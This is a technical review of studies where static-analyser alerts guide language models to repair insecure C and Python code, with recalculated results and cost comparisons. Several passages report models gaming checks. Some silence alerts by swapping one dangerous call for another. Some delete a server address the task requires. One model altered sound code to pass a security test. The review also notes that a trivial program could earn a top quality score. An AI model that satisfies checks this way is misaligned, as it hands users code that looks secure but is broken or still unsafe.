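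The January paper calls CodeLlama a "stubborn" model because its alert rate was still 22.19 per cent after repair. Its conclusion gives the reductions in vulnerabilities as 96 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and "over 36%" for CodeLlama, but the first figure is a relative reduction and the second is in percentage points. In relative terms, the alert rate fell by 96 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and 62 per cent for CodeLlama. In percentage points, it fell by 34.9 and 36.4 respectively. CodeLlama did end with many more alerts, but the contrast is smaller than the paper suggests.

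### The July version and its quality score

Sriram and colleagues changed the system so that it no longer uses KLEE during repairs and runs it only once, on the final program. They also stopped showing the model old programs as examples, because small models tend to copy them. Instead, the system retrieves up to three clean programs for similar tasks and condenses them into at most seven pieces of advice, such as checking that a memory allocation succeeded. Once it has three clean programs, it can add up to two insecure ones and derive at most three warnings from them.

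The model writes a first program from the task and a short security checklist. GCC compiles it, and CodeQL analyses it if it compiles, so the stated priority of security over compilation can apply only after that. The model then has up to three repairs, each based on the current code, the error messages and the retrieved advice. The system keeps the best of the four programs according to this quality score:

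| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program does not compile |
| 0.25 | It compiles, but meets none of the conditions below |
| 0.50 | It compiles and KLEE can analyse it, but CodeQL raises an alert |
| 0.75 | It compiles and CodeQL raises no alert |
| 1.00 | It compiles, CodeQL raises no alert and KLEE finds no violation |

Every program also goes into the store with its score, and the store keeps at most 500 entries by discarding the worst. Only programs that score above 0.60 can serve as good examples.

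The score has some weaknesses as a gate. KLEE runs only after the system has chosen the final program, so the scores that depend on its result cannot help choose between candidates. The score also ignores the number of alerts, so a repair that removes nine out of ten does not raise it. Most importantly, the score does not measure whether the program does the task. A C program whose main function only returns 0 would compile, raise no alerts and produce no KLEE errors, so it could score 1.00 and serve as a good example for later tasks.

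### Recalculating the July results

The July figures are easier to interpret than the January ones because Sriram and colleagues separately count the programs that do not compile, so each program falls into one of three groups. The first two rows below are their results, and the other two follow from them. All figures are percentages.

| Result | DeepSeek-Coder before | DeepSeek-Coder after | CodeLlama before | CodeLlama after |
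|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 42.4 | 21.8 | 45.6 | 27.5 |
| Compiles, with an alert | 34.6 | 15.2 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| Compiles, no alert | 22.9 | 63.1 | 5.9 | 53.2 |
| No alert, as a share of compiled programs | 39.9 | 80.6 | 10.9 | 73.4 |

If n is the share of all programs that do not compile and a is the share with an alert, the last row is

1 − a / (1 − n).

For CodeLlama after repair, the clean share of compiled programs is 1 − 0.1932 / 0.7250, or 73.4 per cent. Sriram and colleagues give the same figure, and the formula also reproduces their 10.9 per cent for CodeLlama before repair and 80.6 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder after it. For DeepSeek-Coder before repair, however, they give 65.4 per cent, while the formula gives 39.9. Their figure is 100 minus 34.62, which counts as clean the programs that do not compile. This mistake understates their system's improvement with DeepSeek-Coder,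 which was about 41 points, not 15.

Most of the improvement came from fewer alerts in code that compiled. If DeepSeek-Coder's programs had compiled as often as they did after repair but kept their original alert rate, only 31 per cent would have compiled without an alert. With the original compilation rate and the improved alert rate, 46 per cent would have done so. For CodeLlama, the figures are 8 and 40 per cent.

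The gain is still smaller than in January. DeepSeek-Coder's alert rate fell by 19.5 points to 15.2 per cent in July, compared with a fall of 34.9 points to 1.5 per cent in January. The tasks, the prompts, the use of earlier repairs and the role of KLEE all changed between the two versions, so the results do not show which change caused the difference.

KLEE adds little evidence of its own in July. The share of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that it could analyse rose from 56.8 to 77.4 per cent, almost entirely because more programs compiled. Of the programs that compiled, KLEE could analyse between 98 and 99.5 per cent for both models, before and after repair. Sriram and colleagues count the rise as an improvement, but they do not report how many violations KLEE found, which would have been a more useful check on CodeQL.

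### What the remaining alerts say about the gain

CodeQL alerts fell from 15,088 to 2,463 (84 per cent) for CodeLlama and from 3,292 to 1,870 (43 per cent) for DeepSeek-Coder. CodeLlama's reduction looks much larger partly because its flagged programs had about six alerts each before repair, compared with 1.9 for DeepSeek-Coder. The average for DeepSeek-Coder's flagged programs rose to 2.5 after repair, which suggests that the loop cleaned programs with few alerts more often than difficult ones.

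Many of these alerts are not serious. About 40 per cent of those left after repair did not match any category in a list of software flaws from the US standards agency NIST. Some were about unused variables, for example. The largest group that did match concerned unusual conditions that a program fails to handle, mainly input functions whose result it never checks. This group made up 51.8 per cent of CodeLlama's remaining alerts and 40.8 per cent of DeepSeek-Coder's. A typical repair is short:

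```c
/* Before: n may have no valid value if the input is not a number */
scanf("%d", &n);

/* After */
if (scanf("%d", &n) != 1) return 1;
```

This is good practice, but in a small exercise it rarely stops an attack. Unchecked input was also among the most frequent alerts in the first drafts, and the system's advice includes checking the result of `scanf`. A large part of the improvement could therefore come from this one habit, which a fixed sentence in the first prompt might produce without any loop.

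No experiment has tested that explanation. Neither version includes an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time, so no one can tell how much the compiler messages, CodeQL's alerts, the retrieved repairs and the additional attempts each contributed. Sriram and colleagues plan one for a later paper. The store of repairs makes the question harder because it fills up during the evaluation. Late tasks get more help than early ones, so the average depends on the number of tasks and possibly on their order.

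Neither version runs ordinary functional tests. KLEE can find crashes and violated assertions, but it cannot check whether a sorting program sorts unless someone has written that requirement into the harness. The 63.1 and 53.2 per cent of programs that compiled without an alert are therefore upper limits on the share that also worked, and some of the gain may come from programs that do less than the task requires.

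The choice of model mattered about as much as the loop. Sriram and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, but only without repair. Of its first drafts, 27.2 per cent did not compile and 27.9 per cent had an alert, so the other 44.9 per cent compiled without one. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen2.5 would have raised that share by 39 points with one model call per task, while the repair loop raised CodeLlama's share by 47 points with up to four calls.

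## When does an alert lead to a fix, and when does it break the program?

An alert tends to produce a working repair when it points to a real flaw, the task does not require the flagged code, and the model can make the change. Lunghi and colleagues found that all three conditions held in only some of their experiments. They compared five ways of guiding a model on three Python benchmarks and measured how often the code was both functional and secure, a rate not reported for the six systems above. One of their three models improved significantly on one benchmark, and the other two improved on none.

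### Three benchmarks with different alerts

The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash from 2026. Lunghi and colleagues chose the benchmarks based on how well the alerts matched real flaws and the demands of the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How they judged function | How they judged security | Alerts on the models' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
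| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Unit tests | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | Requests to the running server | Exploits | The most frequent one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | GPT-5.1 as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Frequent by design |

Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *RiskyPy* how they built a 101-task version of that benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote tasks that combined risky activities, such as running shell commands and parsing XML. They kept a task if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a second model's solution. This selection rule makes RiskyPy the most favourable of the three benchmarks for an analyser. The benchmark may also favour DeepSeek if the same model wrote the 73 tasks in the comparison.

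On RiskyPy, a language model judges whether a program is secure. To check its labels, Lunghi and colleagues had two engineers label 50 programs. The engineers agreed with each other on only 33, and the model gave the same label on 28 of those.

Even on RiskyPy, the alerts were poor evidence of a flaw. Between 47.6 and 61.2 per cent of the flagged working programs were insecure, compared with 45.5 to 58.0 per cent of all working programs. In roughly half of these cases, a model was therefore asked to change code that was already safe. On SecEvalPlus, recall was so low that even perfect repairs of every flagged program would have left more than 94 per cent of the working but insecure programs unrepaired.

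### Stopping the model at the flagged line

FDSP and PromSec, described earlier, check the code only after the model has written a whole program. Self-Refine does too, but it has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser. Lunghi and colleagues included Self-Refine to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of revising.

Their own two strategies, Comment and Steering, interrupt the model while it is writing. Jiang and Dong (2024), in *ROCODE*, had already combined program analysis with this kind of rollback to stop early errors from accumulating. Suppose a model is writing a calculator like the one in BaxBench and reaches the last line of this function:

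```python
def calculate(expression):
    """Return the value of an expression such as "2+3"."""
    # We will now work out the value of the expression
    return eval(expression)
```

Python's `eval` runs the user's text as code. The rollback then works as follows.

1. After each new line, a controlling program runs Semgrep, provided that the code so far parses.
2. Semgrep flags `eval`, and the controlling program stops the model.
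3. Comment deletes everything after the last "We will now" comment before the flagged line. (Its prompt asks the model to write such comments.) It then inserts a new comment, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and contains Semgrep's message.
4. Steering instead deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It leaves the remaining code alone and adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with the CWE number and a recommended fix.
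5. The model continues from where the code now ends.

If the same alert appears again in the next round, Steering deletes the whole program, because an early decision can make the model write the same line again. For example, a model that has imported a package tends to use it. If the alert remains after five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with the analyser switched off, so the user at least gets complete code.

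GPT-5.2 wrote one recommended fix for each Python rule before the experiment. The prompt instructs the model to follow a recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task. The prompt holds at most two alerts, and a third replaces the oldest, so a model could reintroduce a flaw after the alert for it is removed.

### One model gains on one benchmark

The table gives the functional-and-secure rate as a percentage. The last two columns show the Qwen models on RiskyPy, the benchmark that should suit the analysers best.

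| Strategy | DeepSeek, SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek, BaxBench | DeepSeek, RiskyPy | Qwen 14B, RiskyPy | Qwen 72B, RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.4 | 38.9 | 52.5 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| Self-Refine | 31.2 | 37.7 | 63.5 | 31.5 | 25.6 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 31.2 | 2.4 | 66.2 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 30.2 | 24.6 | 61.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| PromSec | 29.3 | 38.1 | 44.7 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
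| Comment | 34.3 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 28.6 | 64.4 | 28.8 | 30.6 |

The study's only statistically significant improvements came from FDSP with Bandit, Steering and Self-Refine, all with DeepSeek on RiskyPy. Over three runs of 73 tasks, they produced 145, 141 and 139 good programs, compared with 115 without guidance. Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, came within two programs of Steering, so DeepSeek could achieve much of this improvement without one, and the analyser mainly reduced token use.

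The improvement also came with some loss of function. Steering raised the number of DeepSeek's programs that the judge considered safe from 119 to 170, but 29 of those 170 did not work. On SecEvalPlus, Steering and Comment gained about three points, which could be chance. On BaxBench, no method improved the results, and Steering and both versions of FDSP made them significantly worse.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any strategy on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering raised Qwen 72B's share of safe programs from 42.0 to 56.6 per cent but lowered its share of working programs from 82.6 to 62.6 per cent. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found a similar loss in two small models after repairs guided by Bandit. The share of working programs fell from 57.4 to 29.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 72.3 to 37.6 per cent for Seed-Coder-8B. More programs both worked and raised no Bandit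 alert, but this may overstate the gain in safety because Bandit had also guided the repairs.

Lunghi and colleagues show how misleading that kind of score can be. On RiskyPy, they compared each model's results without guidance to its results with the two versions of FDSP, Comment and Steering, making 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 points, but the judge's functional-and-secure rate rose significantly in only two. With Steering, Qwen 72B's working and alert-free share rose from 19.2 to 44.3 per cent, while its functional-and-secure rate fell by four points.

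PromSec did worst in the new comparison on RiskyPy. It used more tokens than any other strategy, and only one of Qwen 14B's 73 programs still worked. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024) had reported in *PromSec* that the method resolved every vulnerability in their tests and needed less than a tenth as many model queries as an earlier method. The published code came without a trained version of PromSec's graph network, so Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own, which may explain some of the failures.

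### Why the cheapest strategy can be slow

Comment and Steering used between 0.9 and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the unguided model, because a rollback keeps the code before the deletion point. The strategies that revise whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many. The costs on RiskyPy, as multiples of the unguided run, were:

| Strategy | DeepSeek, tokens | DeepSeek, time | Qwen 72B, tokens | Qwen 72B, time |
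|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 18.3 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 9.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| PromSec | 24.1 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| Comment | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Steering | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With DeepSeek, Steering used less than a fifth of FDSP's tokens but took longer, about 19 seconds per program compared with 16. DeepSeek writes an unguided program in only two seconds, so most of Steering's time goes to running Semgrep after every line and restarting the request after every rollback. Qwen 72B takes 20 seconds to write an unguided program, so the same overhead matters less. With Qwen, Steering took about 34 seconds and FDSP about 160. The token counts exclude input, which would raise the totals for strategies that send the whole program back with each call.

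### What became of each alert

To see why Steering helped or failed, Lunghi and colleagues looked at every rule that had interrupted a program. They compared the guided program with the unguided one for the same task, and gave each pair of program and rule the first of these labels that fitted:

- **Did nothing:** the rule still flags the final code, or the unguided program was already secure.
- **Broke:** the unguided program worked and the guided one does not.
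- **Already broken:** the unguided program did not work either.
- **Silenced:** the alert has gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- **Solved:** the alert has gone, and the program works and is secure.

A silenced alert can mean that the model repaired the flagged line but another weakness remained, because the verdict covers the whole program. It can also mean that the model replaced one dangerous call with another. For example, changing `subprocess.run(command, shell=True)` to `os.popen(command)` clears the alert about `shell=True`, but `os.popen` also uses a shell. *Toward Secure Code Generation* uses `os.popen` as the insecure solution in a command-injection task. On RiskyPy, 8.6 to 12.1 per cent of the pairs ended up as silenced.

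The counts of broken programs below are too low because of the order in which the labels are applied. If the unguided program worked and was secure, and Steering broke it, the pair is labelled "did nothing". On RiskyPy, DeepSeek's number of working programs fell from 211 to 180, a loss of 31. Yet only 32 of its pairs on all three benchmarks are labelled "broke", and 18 of those belong to a rule that never interrupted a RiskyPy program. That leaves at most 14 for RiskyPy, so at least 17 of the 31 lost programs must be under another label, most likely "did nothing".

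### Local and structural fixes

Some alerts need only a local fix, which changes just the flagged line. Others need a structural fix, which changes how the surrounding code works. The table compares one rule of each kind with a third rule that flags something the task requires. It counts pairs and covers one run for Qwen 14B and three for the other models.

| Rule | Model | Pairs | Solved | Broke | Silenced | Did nothing | Already broken |
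|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML parser (local) | Qwen 14B | 33 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 23 | 1 |
| | Qwen 72B | 99 | 9 | 6 | 17 | 65 | 2 |
| | DeepSeek | 99 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 54 | 3 |
| `eval` (structural) | Qwen 14B | 19 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| | Qwen 72B | 63 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek | 33 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| `0.0.0.0` (required) | Qwen 14B | 27 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| | Qwen 72B | 82 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 57 | 12 |
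| | DeepSeek | 78 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 56 | 4 |

The XML rule, Semgrep's *use-defused-xml*, flags any import of Python's built-in XML library and recommends a hardened replacement. The fix is often a single line:

```python
from xml.etree import ElementTree        # flagged
from defusedxml import ElementTree       # not flagged
```

How much security the new import adds depends on the installation. Recent versions of Python's own XML libraries do not expand external entities by default, according to CodeQL's *XML external entity expansion*, so an attacker cannot use them to read local files unless the programmer has enabled expansion. According to the Python documentation that Debian distributes, versions of the underlying parser before 2.7.2 may be vulnerable to the "billion laughs" attack, in which a tiny file expands until it exhausts the memory. Most of DeepSeek's 30 solved XML pairs come from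 RiskyPy, where the label depends on whether GPT-5.1 considered the old parser exploitable. If GPT-5.1 judged the old parser too strictly, the count is too high.

`eval` has no such replacement. According to the message of Semgrep's *eval-detected* rule, outside input may lead to code injection, so the programmer should keep outside sources from defining the evaluated text. A calculator can't follow this advice because it has to evaluate what the user types. Replacing `eval` with Python's `ast.literal_eval` clears the alert but breaks the calculator, because `ast.literal_eval` accepts only plain values and rejects `2+3`. A sound repair has to parse the expression and compute the result itself.

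DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` pairs and broke none, a better result than it had with the XML parser. Qwen 72B solved two and broke 23. Whether a fix is local is therefore a better guide to what a weak model can do than to which alerts are worth sending to a strong one. Qwen 72B has five times as many parameters as Qwen 14B and did only slightly better, so size alone does not explain DeepSeek's lead. DeepSeek differs from both Qwen models in developer, age and size, and the study can't separate these causes.

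Changing a shell command into an argument list did more harm than good with all three models, although for DeepSeek the margin was one pair out of 45. For example, the new version of the `archive` function no longer expanded `*.txt`.

The evidence on rules is limited. Of Semgrep's 225 rules, 11 interrupted a program, and only six did so ten or more times with any one model. Only the XML rule supports the claim that local fixes work better across models.

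### When the task requires what the alert forbids

BaxBench requires the server to listen on `0.0.0.0`, which means that it accepts connections from outside its container. Semgrep flags exactly this line:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # flagged, but the task requires it
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # not flagged, unreachable from outside
```

The address in the second line accepts connections only from inside the container. In 83 cases the rule interrupted an application whose unguided version worked. In 79 of them the models removed the required address even though they were prompted to put the task first, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. Only 38 of the 79 count as "broke" in the table above. The other 41 must count as "did nothing", probably because nothing was wrong with the unguided application.

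The change also makes the applications look more secure. With Steering, exploits succeeded against 22.2 per cent of DeepSeek's applications instead of 32.1 per cent, partly because the change made servers unreachable for users and attackers alike. The share of working applications fell from 65.9 to 48.0 per cent.

FDSP broke even more applications when Bandit guided it. Only 2.4 per cent of DeepSeek's applications worked, and none from either Qwen model did, because the repairs rewrote the address. But in the final scoring, Bandit flagged only 0.8 per cent of DeepSeek's unguided applications, so FDSP should rarely have had anything to repair. Bandit probably ran with different settings in the loop and in the scoring.

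Models do not always change their code to clear an alert. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address the user supplies, and Semgrep flags such requests too. DeepSeek's final code still contained the flagged request in 53.4 per cent of 73 cases. A likely reason is that removing the request would obviously leave the task undone, whereas a server with the wrong address still looks complete.

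Models can also overcomply with tests. SecGent's repairs broke 11 sound programs, and Al Mamun and Uddin traced seven of these failures to the model GPT-OSS. In each of the seven, the original program passed the benchmark's own tests but failed a security test that SecGent had written, and GPT-OSS changed sound code to satisfy that test.

### Which failures would a test gate catch?

None of the strategies checked that the program still worked before accepting a fix. An ordinary functional test would catch most of the damage from structural fixes, such as a calculator that rejects `2+3`. If the test failed, the loop could return the unguided program instead.

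For Steering, this means one additional call, because it never lets the model finish an unguided program. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, the cost would rise from 1.7 to about 2.7 times that of the unguided run, still far below FDSP's 9.8. The labels don't show 17 or more of the programs that Steering broke. If those programs were secure before, restoring 17 of them would raise the share of programs that are both functional and secure from 64 to about 72 per cent. This rough estimate assumes that the tests catch every break.

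The wrong server address is harder to catch. Unit tests that call the application's functions pass, and so do tests that send requests from inside the same container. The fault appears only when something outside the container tries to connect, which for many projects means after deployment. BaxBench's tests detect it because they connect from outside. Flask's *Development Server* warns against using Flask's built-in server in production, and in some deployments the fault would never appear, because a production server normally takes its address from its own settings and ignores the flagged line.

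A local fix can also fail on deployment. The hardened XML library is a separate package, so a program that passes every test where the library is installed may crash on a machine without it.

How many bad patches tests catch also depends on what the alerts concern. Joos and colleagues switched off parts of CodeCureAgent's gate for 1,000 alerts in Java projects, most of them about style. Nine bad patches got through without the tests, 123 without the tests and the second analysis, and 249 with no checks at all. Tests mattered little there because style repairs seldom change what a program does. By contrast, DeepSeek lost about one in seven of its working programs when Steering was used on RiskyPy.

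### How far these results reach

The only significant gains are on RiskyPy, the one benchmark where nobody ran the programs. GPT-5.1 read the code and judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had three experienced reviewers judge whether 30 of the programs worked, and one reviewer rejected three while another rejected 24. GPT-5.1 agreed with the reviewers' majority on 26 of 29 programs, but the reviewers disagreed so widely that it is somewhat unclear what "works" means on this benchmark.

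It is also unclear why Steering helped. Comment, which passed on only Semgrep's message, lowered DeepSeek's rate on RiskyPy from 52.5 to 45.7 per cent, a change that could be chance. Steering added GPT-5.2's recommendations and the option to start again, and raised the rate to 64.4 per cent. The advice may therefore have mattered more than the alert, and the model that gave the advice was a close relative of the one that judged the results. The study did not test simply giving a model security advice in its first prompt.

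The experiments used single Python files and models without an agent, meaning software that lets a model open other files and run commands. An agent could read the deployment settings before changing a server address, or start the program to see whether it still worked. The experiments also left out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. Its data-flow analysis might have raised fewer false alarms, so the low precision on RiskyPy applies to Bandit and Semgrep, not to static analysis in general.

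### Filtering alerts

The simplest remedy is to drop an alert before it reaches the model if the task or the deployment requires the flagged code. Someone has to decide which alerts to drop, because the analyser's confidence ratings don't identify them. Semgrep gives high confidence to the server-address rule, which never led to a repair, and low confidence to the XML rule, the only rule that did more good than harm with two of the three models. A filter that kept only high-confidence rules would therefore keep the server-address rule and drop the XML rule, which is the opposite of what the results support.

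Lunghi and colleagues also recommend forwarding only alerts with a clear local fix. Their counts allow a rough comparison of the two policies. Each cell gives the number of pairs Steering solved, then the number it broke.

| Rules that reach the model | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 / 24 | 15 / 51 | 64 / 32 |
| All except the server address | 1 / 17 | 15 / 38 | 64 / 14 |
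| XML parser only | 0 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 30 / 2 |

For the Qwen models, the narrow policy prevents most of the damage and gives up few repairs. For DeepSeek, it would discard more than half of the repairs. For a strong model, it is better to remove only the rules that conflict with the task and use a gate to catch what breaks. These totals use rules picked after the results were known, and the counts of broken pairs are too low, so they suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

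Rewriting a rule can work better than switching it off. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined why false alarms occurred in Java projects and changed the queries to address those causes. The new queries removed 409 of 500 reviewed false alarms and kept seven of eight real findings. Eight real findings are too few to estimate how many real flaws such changes would miss.

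### Letting the model contest an alert

Lunghi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a third remedy that requires the model to either fix the flagged code or justify it by reference to the task. Joos and colleagues give an example where this would help. SonarQube reported a private field in a Java class as unused and recommended deleting it, but a library generated code that used the field, so deleting it would have broken the program.

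Experiments on auditing suggest that models can be sceptical of alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations C and C++ functions along with true or invented notes from an analyser. Invented alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. However, invented assurances that a check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points.

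This is compatible with the 79 deleted server addresses because the two tasks differ. An auditor can refute a false alarm by reading the code. Semgrep's alert about `0.0.0.0` is accurate, since the server does accept outside connections, and only the task description shows that it should. In both studies, prompt instructions did not reliably make models less deferential. Checking each claim in a separate call recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances for one of Liu and Gao's models. A second model gained less, and its gain could be due to chance.

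A model asked to filter out false alarms may also dismiss real flaws. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, had agents judge 50 CodeQL alerts from Java projects, 31 of them false. With the OpenHands agent framework, GPT-5 recognised 93.3 per cent of the false alarms but also dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 67.7 per cent of the false alarms and dismissed about one real vulnerability in ten. DeepSeek Chat dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 38.7 per cent of the false alarms.

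A model is safer to use for gathering evidence about an alert than for deciding whether the alert is real. In the system described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), GPT-5.5 reconstructs the context of an alert and a program analysis decides whether the error can occur. On 200 alerts from Android drivers, the system removed 102 of 160 false alarms. Versions in which the model decided removed more false alarms but missed between 11 and 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs.

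No program analysis can decide whether a task requires an open server address, so a loop has to rely on the model or a person for that. The loop could let the model keep flagged code only if it quotes the requirement that calls for it, such as the sentence in a BaxBench task that names `0.0.0.0`. A separate model call or ordinary text matching could check that the quoted sentence exists, and the loop could list the contested alerts for a person to read.

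## Do more rounds make the code safer?

When an alert remains after a repair, a loop can run another round. Whether this makes the program safer depends on what the prompt contains and what the loop checks. If each round's prompt includes a security report, the share of programs with alerts falls, mostly in the first round or two. If the prompt only asks the model to improve the code, the model often adds flaws over ten rounds. An analyser used as a gate can stop the number of alerts from rising, but it can also let through a revision that deletes a defence.

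### Ten rounds of general improvement

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed gave GPT-4o ten secure programs in C and Java and asked it to improve them without any outside check. The four types of prompt asked for efficiency, new features, better security or just an improvement. Each program went through ten rounds with each type of prompt, which produced 400 versions. The experiment's "40 rounds" are these four series of ten, so no program went through 40 revisions in a row.

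Shukla and colleagues looked for flaws with three static analysers and by hand, and found 37.6 per cent more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. A percentage rise cannot be calculated for a program that starts with no vulnerabilities, so this figure presumably compares the fifth round with an earlier one.

One series began with a safe C function for allocating memory. When the prompts asked for efficiency, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks in the first round. By the fifth round it had added buffers that are unsafe when several threads run at once, and by the seventh it had written a custom memory pool that could use memory after freeing it. Across the experiment, a 10 per cent increase in complexity was associated with 14.3 per cent more vulnerabilities on average. All 400 versions descend from ten programs, so that ratio may not hold elsewhere.

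Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs that already contained defences against likely attacks. Four types of request gave 96 series of ten rounds. With GPT-4o, 43.7 per cent of the series ended with more Semgrep alerts than they began with. Requests for new features did the most harm, but even requests for better security left 28.6 per cent of the programs with more alerts. (That last rate can only be approximate, because it is not a possible share of 24 series.)

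The results look milder for newer models when only serious flaws are counted. Chen and colleagues found that the number of high or critical alerts rose in 10.5 per cent of the series with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of these alerts per program changed little over ten rounds, rising by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, staying almost the same with Claude and falling by 0.13 with DeepSeek.

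### Rounds with a security report

An early experiment with security feedback had mixed results. Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, took 60 of GPT-4o's C solutions to LeetCode problems, 30 with alerts from Clang's static analyser and 30 without. They then asked GPT-4o for the solutions again, adding an instruction to avoid a particular type of flaw. In the flagged files, alerts fell from 58 to 44, but those about out-of-bounds array access rose from 15 to 18. Four new alerts appeared in files that previously had none.

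This was closer to asking for a second draft than to a repair, because the prompt repeated the problem and named a type of flaw without pointing to a line. Some clean files would probably have gained alerts in any new draft. A new alert also did not always mean a worse program. One task was to decide whether two or more consecutive numbers in a list add up to a multiple of `k`. In simplified form, the two solutions stored the remainders like this:

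```c
/* First solution: one entry per number in the list */
int seen[n];

/* Second solution: one entry per possible remainder */
int *seen = malloc(k * sizeof(int));
```

The first solution raised no alert, although it used memory outside the array when a remainder exceeded the list's length. The second solution had room for every remainder, but Clang flagged it for checking neither `k` nor whether the allocation succeeded. This solution ran out of memory when `k` was one billion. The alert count rose from zero to one, although the first solution arguably had the more dangerous flaw.

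*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested Reflexion, a method in which each prompt includes the model's earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The feedback consisted of CWE labels and short hints from the Insecure Code Detector, a pattern-matching analyser. Five open models answered 1,404 prompts in eight languages and then revised their programs three times. The table gives the percentage of answers that were complete programs without an alert, for the best model, the worst model and the average.

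| Model | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72.86 | 80.20 | 82.83 | 84.47 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 68.30 | 71.51 | 72.22 | 72.51 |
| Average of all five | 70.74 | 76.74 | 78.40 | 79.43 |

The first round produced 69 per cent of the average gain. Datta and colleagues also counted repairs (programs that went from insecure to secure) and regressions (the reverse), each as a share of all prompts. In Qwen's first round, repairs came to nearly 8 per cent and regressions to less than 1 per cent. By the third round, regressions had risen to about 1 to 2 per cent and the net gain had fallen to 1.6 points. Regressions therefore cancelled about two-fifths to just over half of that round's repairs.

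By definition, these regressions occurred in programs that had no alert. The experiment sent those programs back for revision too. The nested loop would have avoided the regressions because it does not revise programs without alerts.

GPT-4o filtered out answers that were not complete code, so a model could not get credit for writing an explanation instead. But the same detector guided the repairs and scored them, and nobody tested whether the programs worked. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly the models cleared alerts than of how many programs became safe.

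Reports can also lead a model to break one security setting while fixing another. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied this in Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and networks. The analyser Checkov ran security checks on each description, and Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large received the errors for up to five rounds. In 13.8 per cent of 5,968 runs, at least one check passed in one round and failed in the next.

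That figure is too high, because one check can apply to several resources. If a description has two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails. It then counts as a regression in the next round even if nothing has changed. A stricter count, which includes only checks that pass for every resource and then fail for every resource, gives 3.3 per cent. But this leaves out a revision that removes encryption from one of two buckets, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

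The rates per round are more informative, because at least a quarter of the runs did not have two consecutive reports to compare. Of the rounds with a report before and after, 5.2 per cent had a regression by the strict count and 24.8 per cent by the loose count. By the loose count, rounds with a regression changed an average of 140 lines, and the others changed 54.

Later rounds can fix a security flaw but add an unnecessary change that breaks the code. In an example from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), a function still passed a file name to a shell command after one round of refinement. Two rounds later, it used an argument list, which removed the injection vulnerability, but the model also added shell quotes around unusual file names such as `my poem.txt`. No shell removes those quotes, so the command looks for a file whose name contains them and fails. The argument list alone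 would have handled the name correctly.

### When the analyser is the gate

A gate that rejects every revision with new alerts might make extra rounds safe. Chen and colleagues tested one with GPT-5-Nano, using the same 24 programs and four types of request, and ran Semgrep after each of the ten rounds. To find damage that Semgrep's rules don't cover, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last version of each program and counted security flaws such as missing checks. The paper calls an increase in these flaws "latent security degradation".

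The table compares the gate with other safeguards, including the paper's own system, also called SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. The middle columns give the percentage of series that ended with more serious Semgrep alerts or more flaws found in Claude's review.

| Check on each revision | More Semgrep alerts | More flaws in the review | Total lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 | 71,998 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 20.8 | 71,348 |
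| Tests | 10.4 | 22.9 | 40,977 |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0 | 12.5 | 39,590 |
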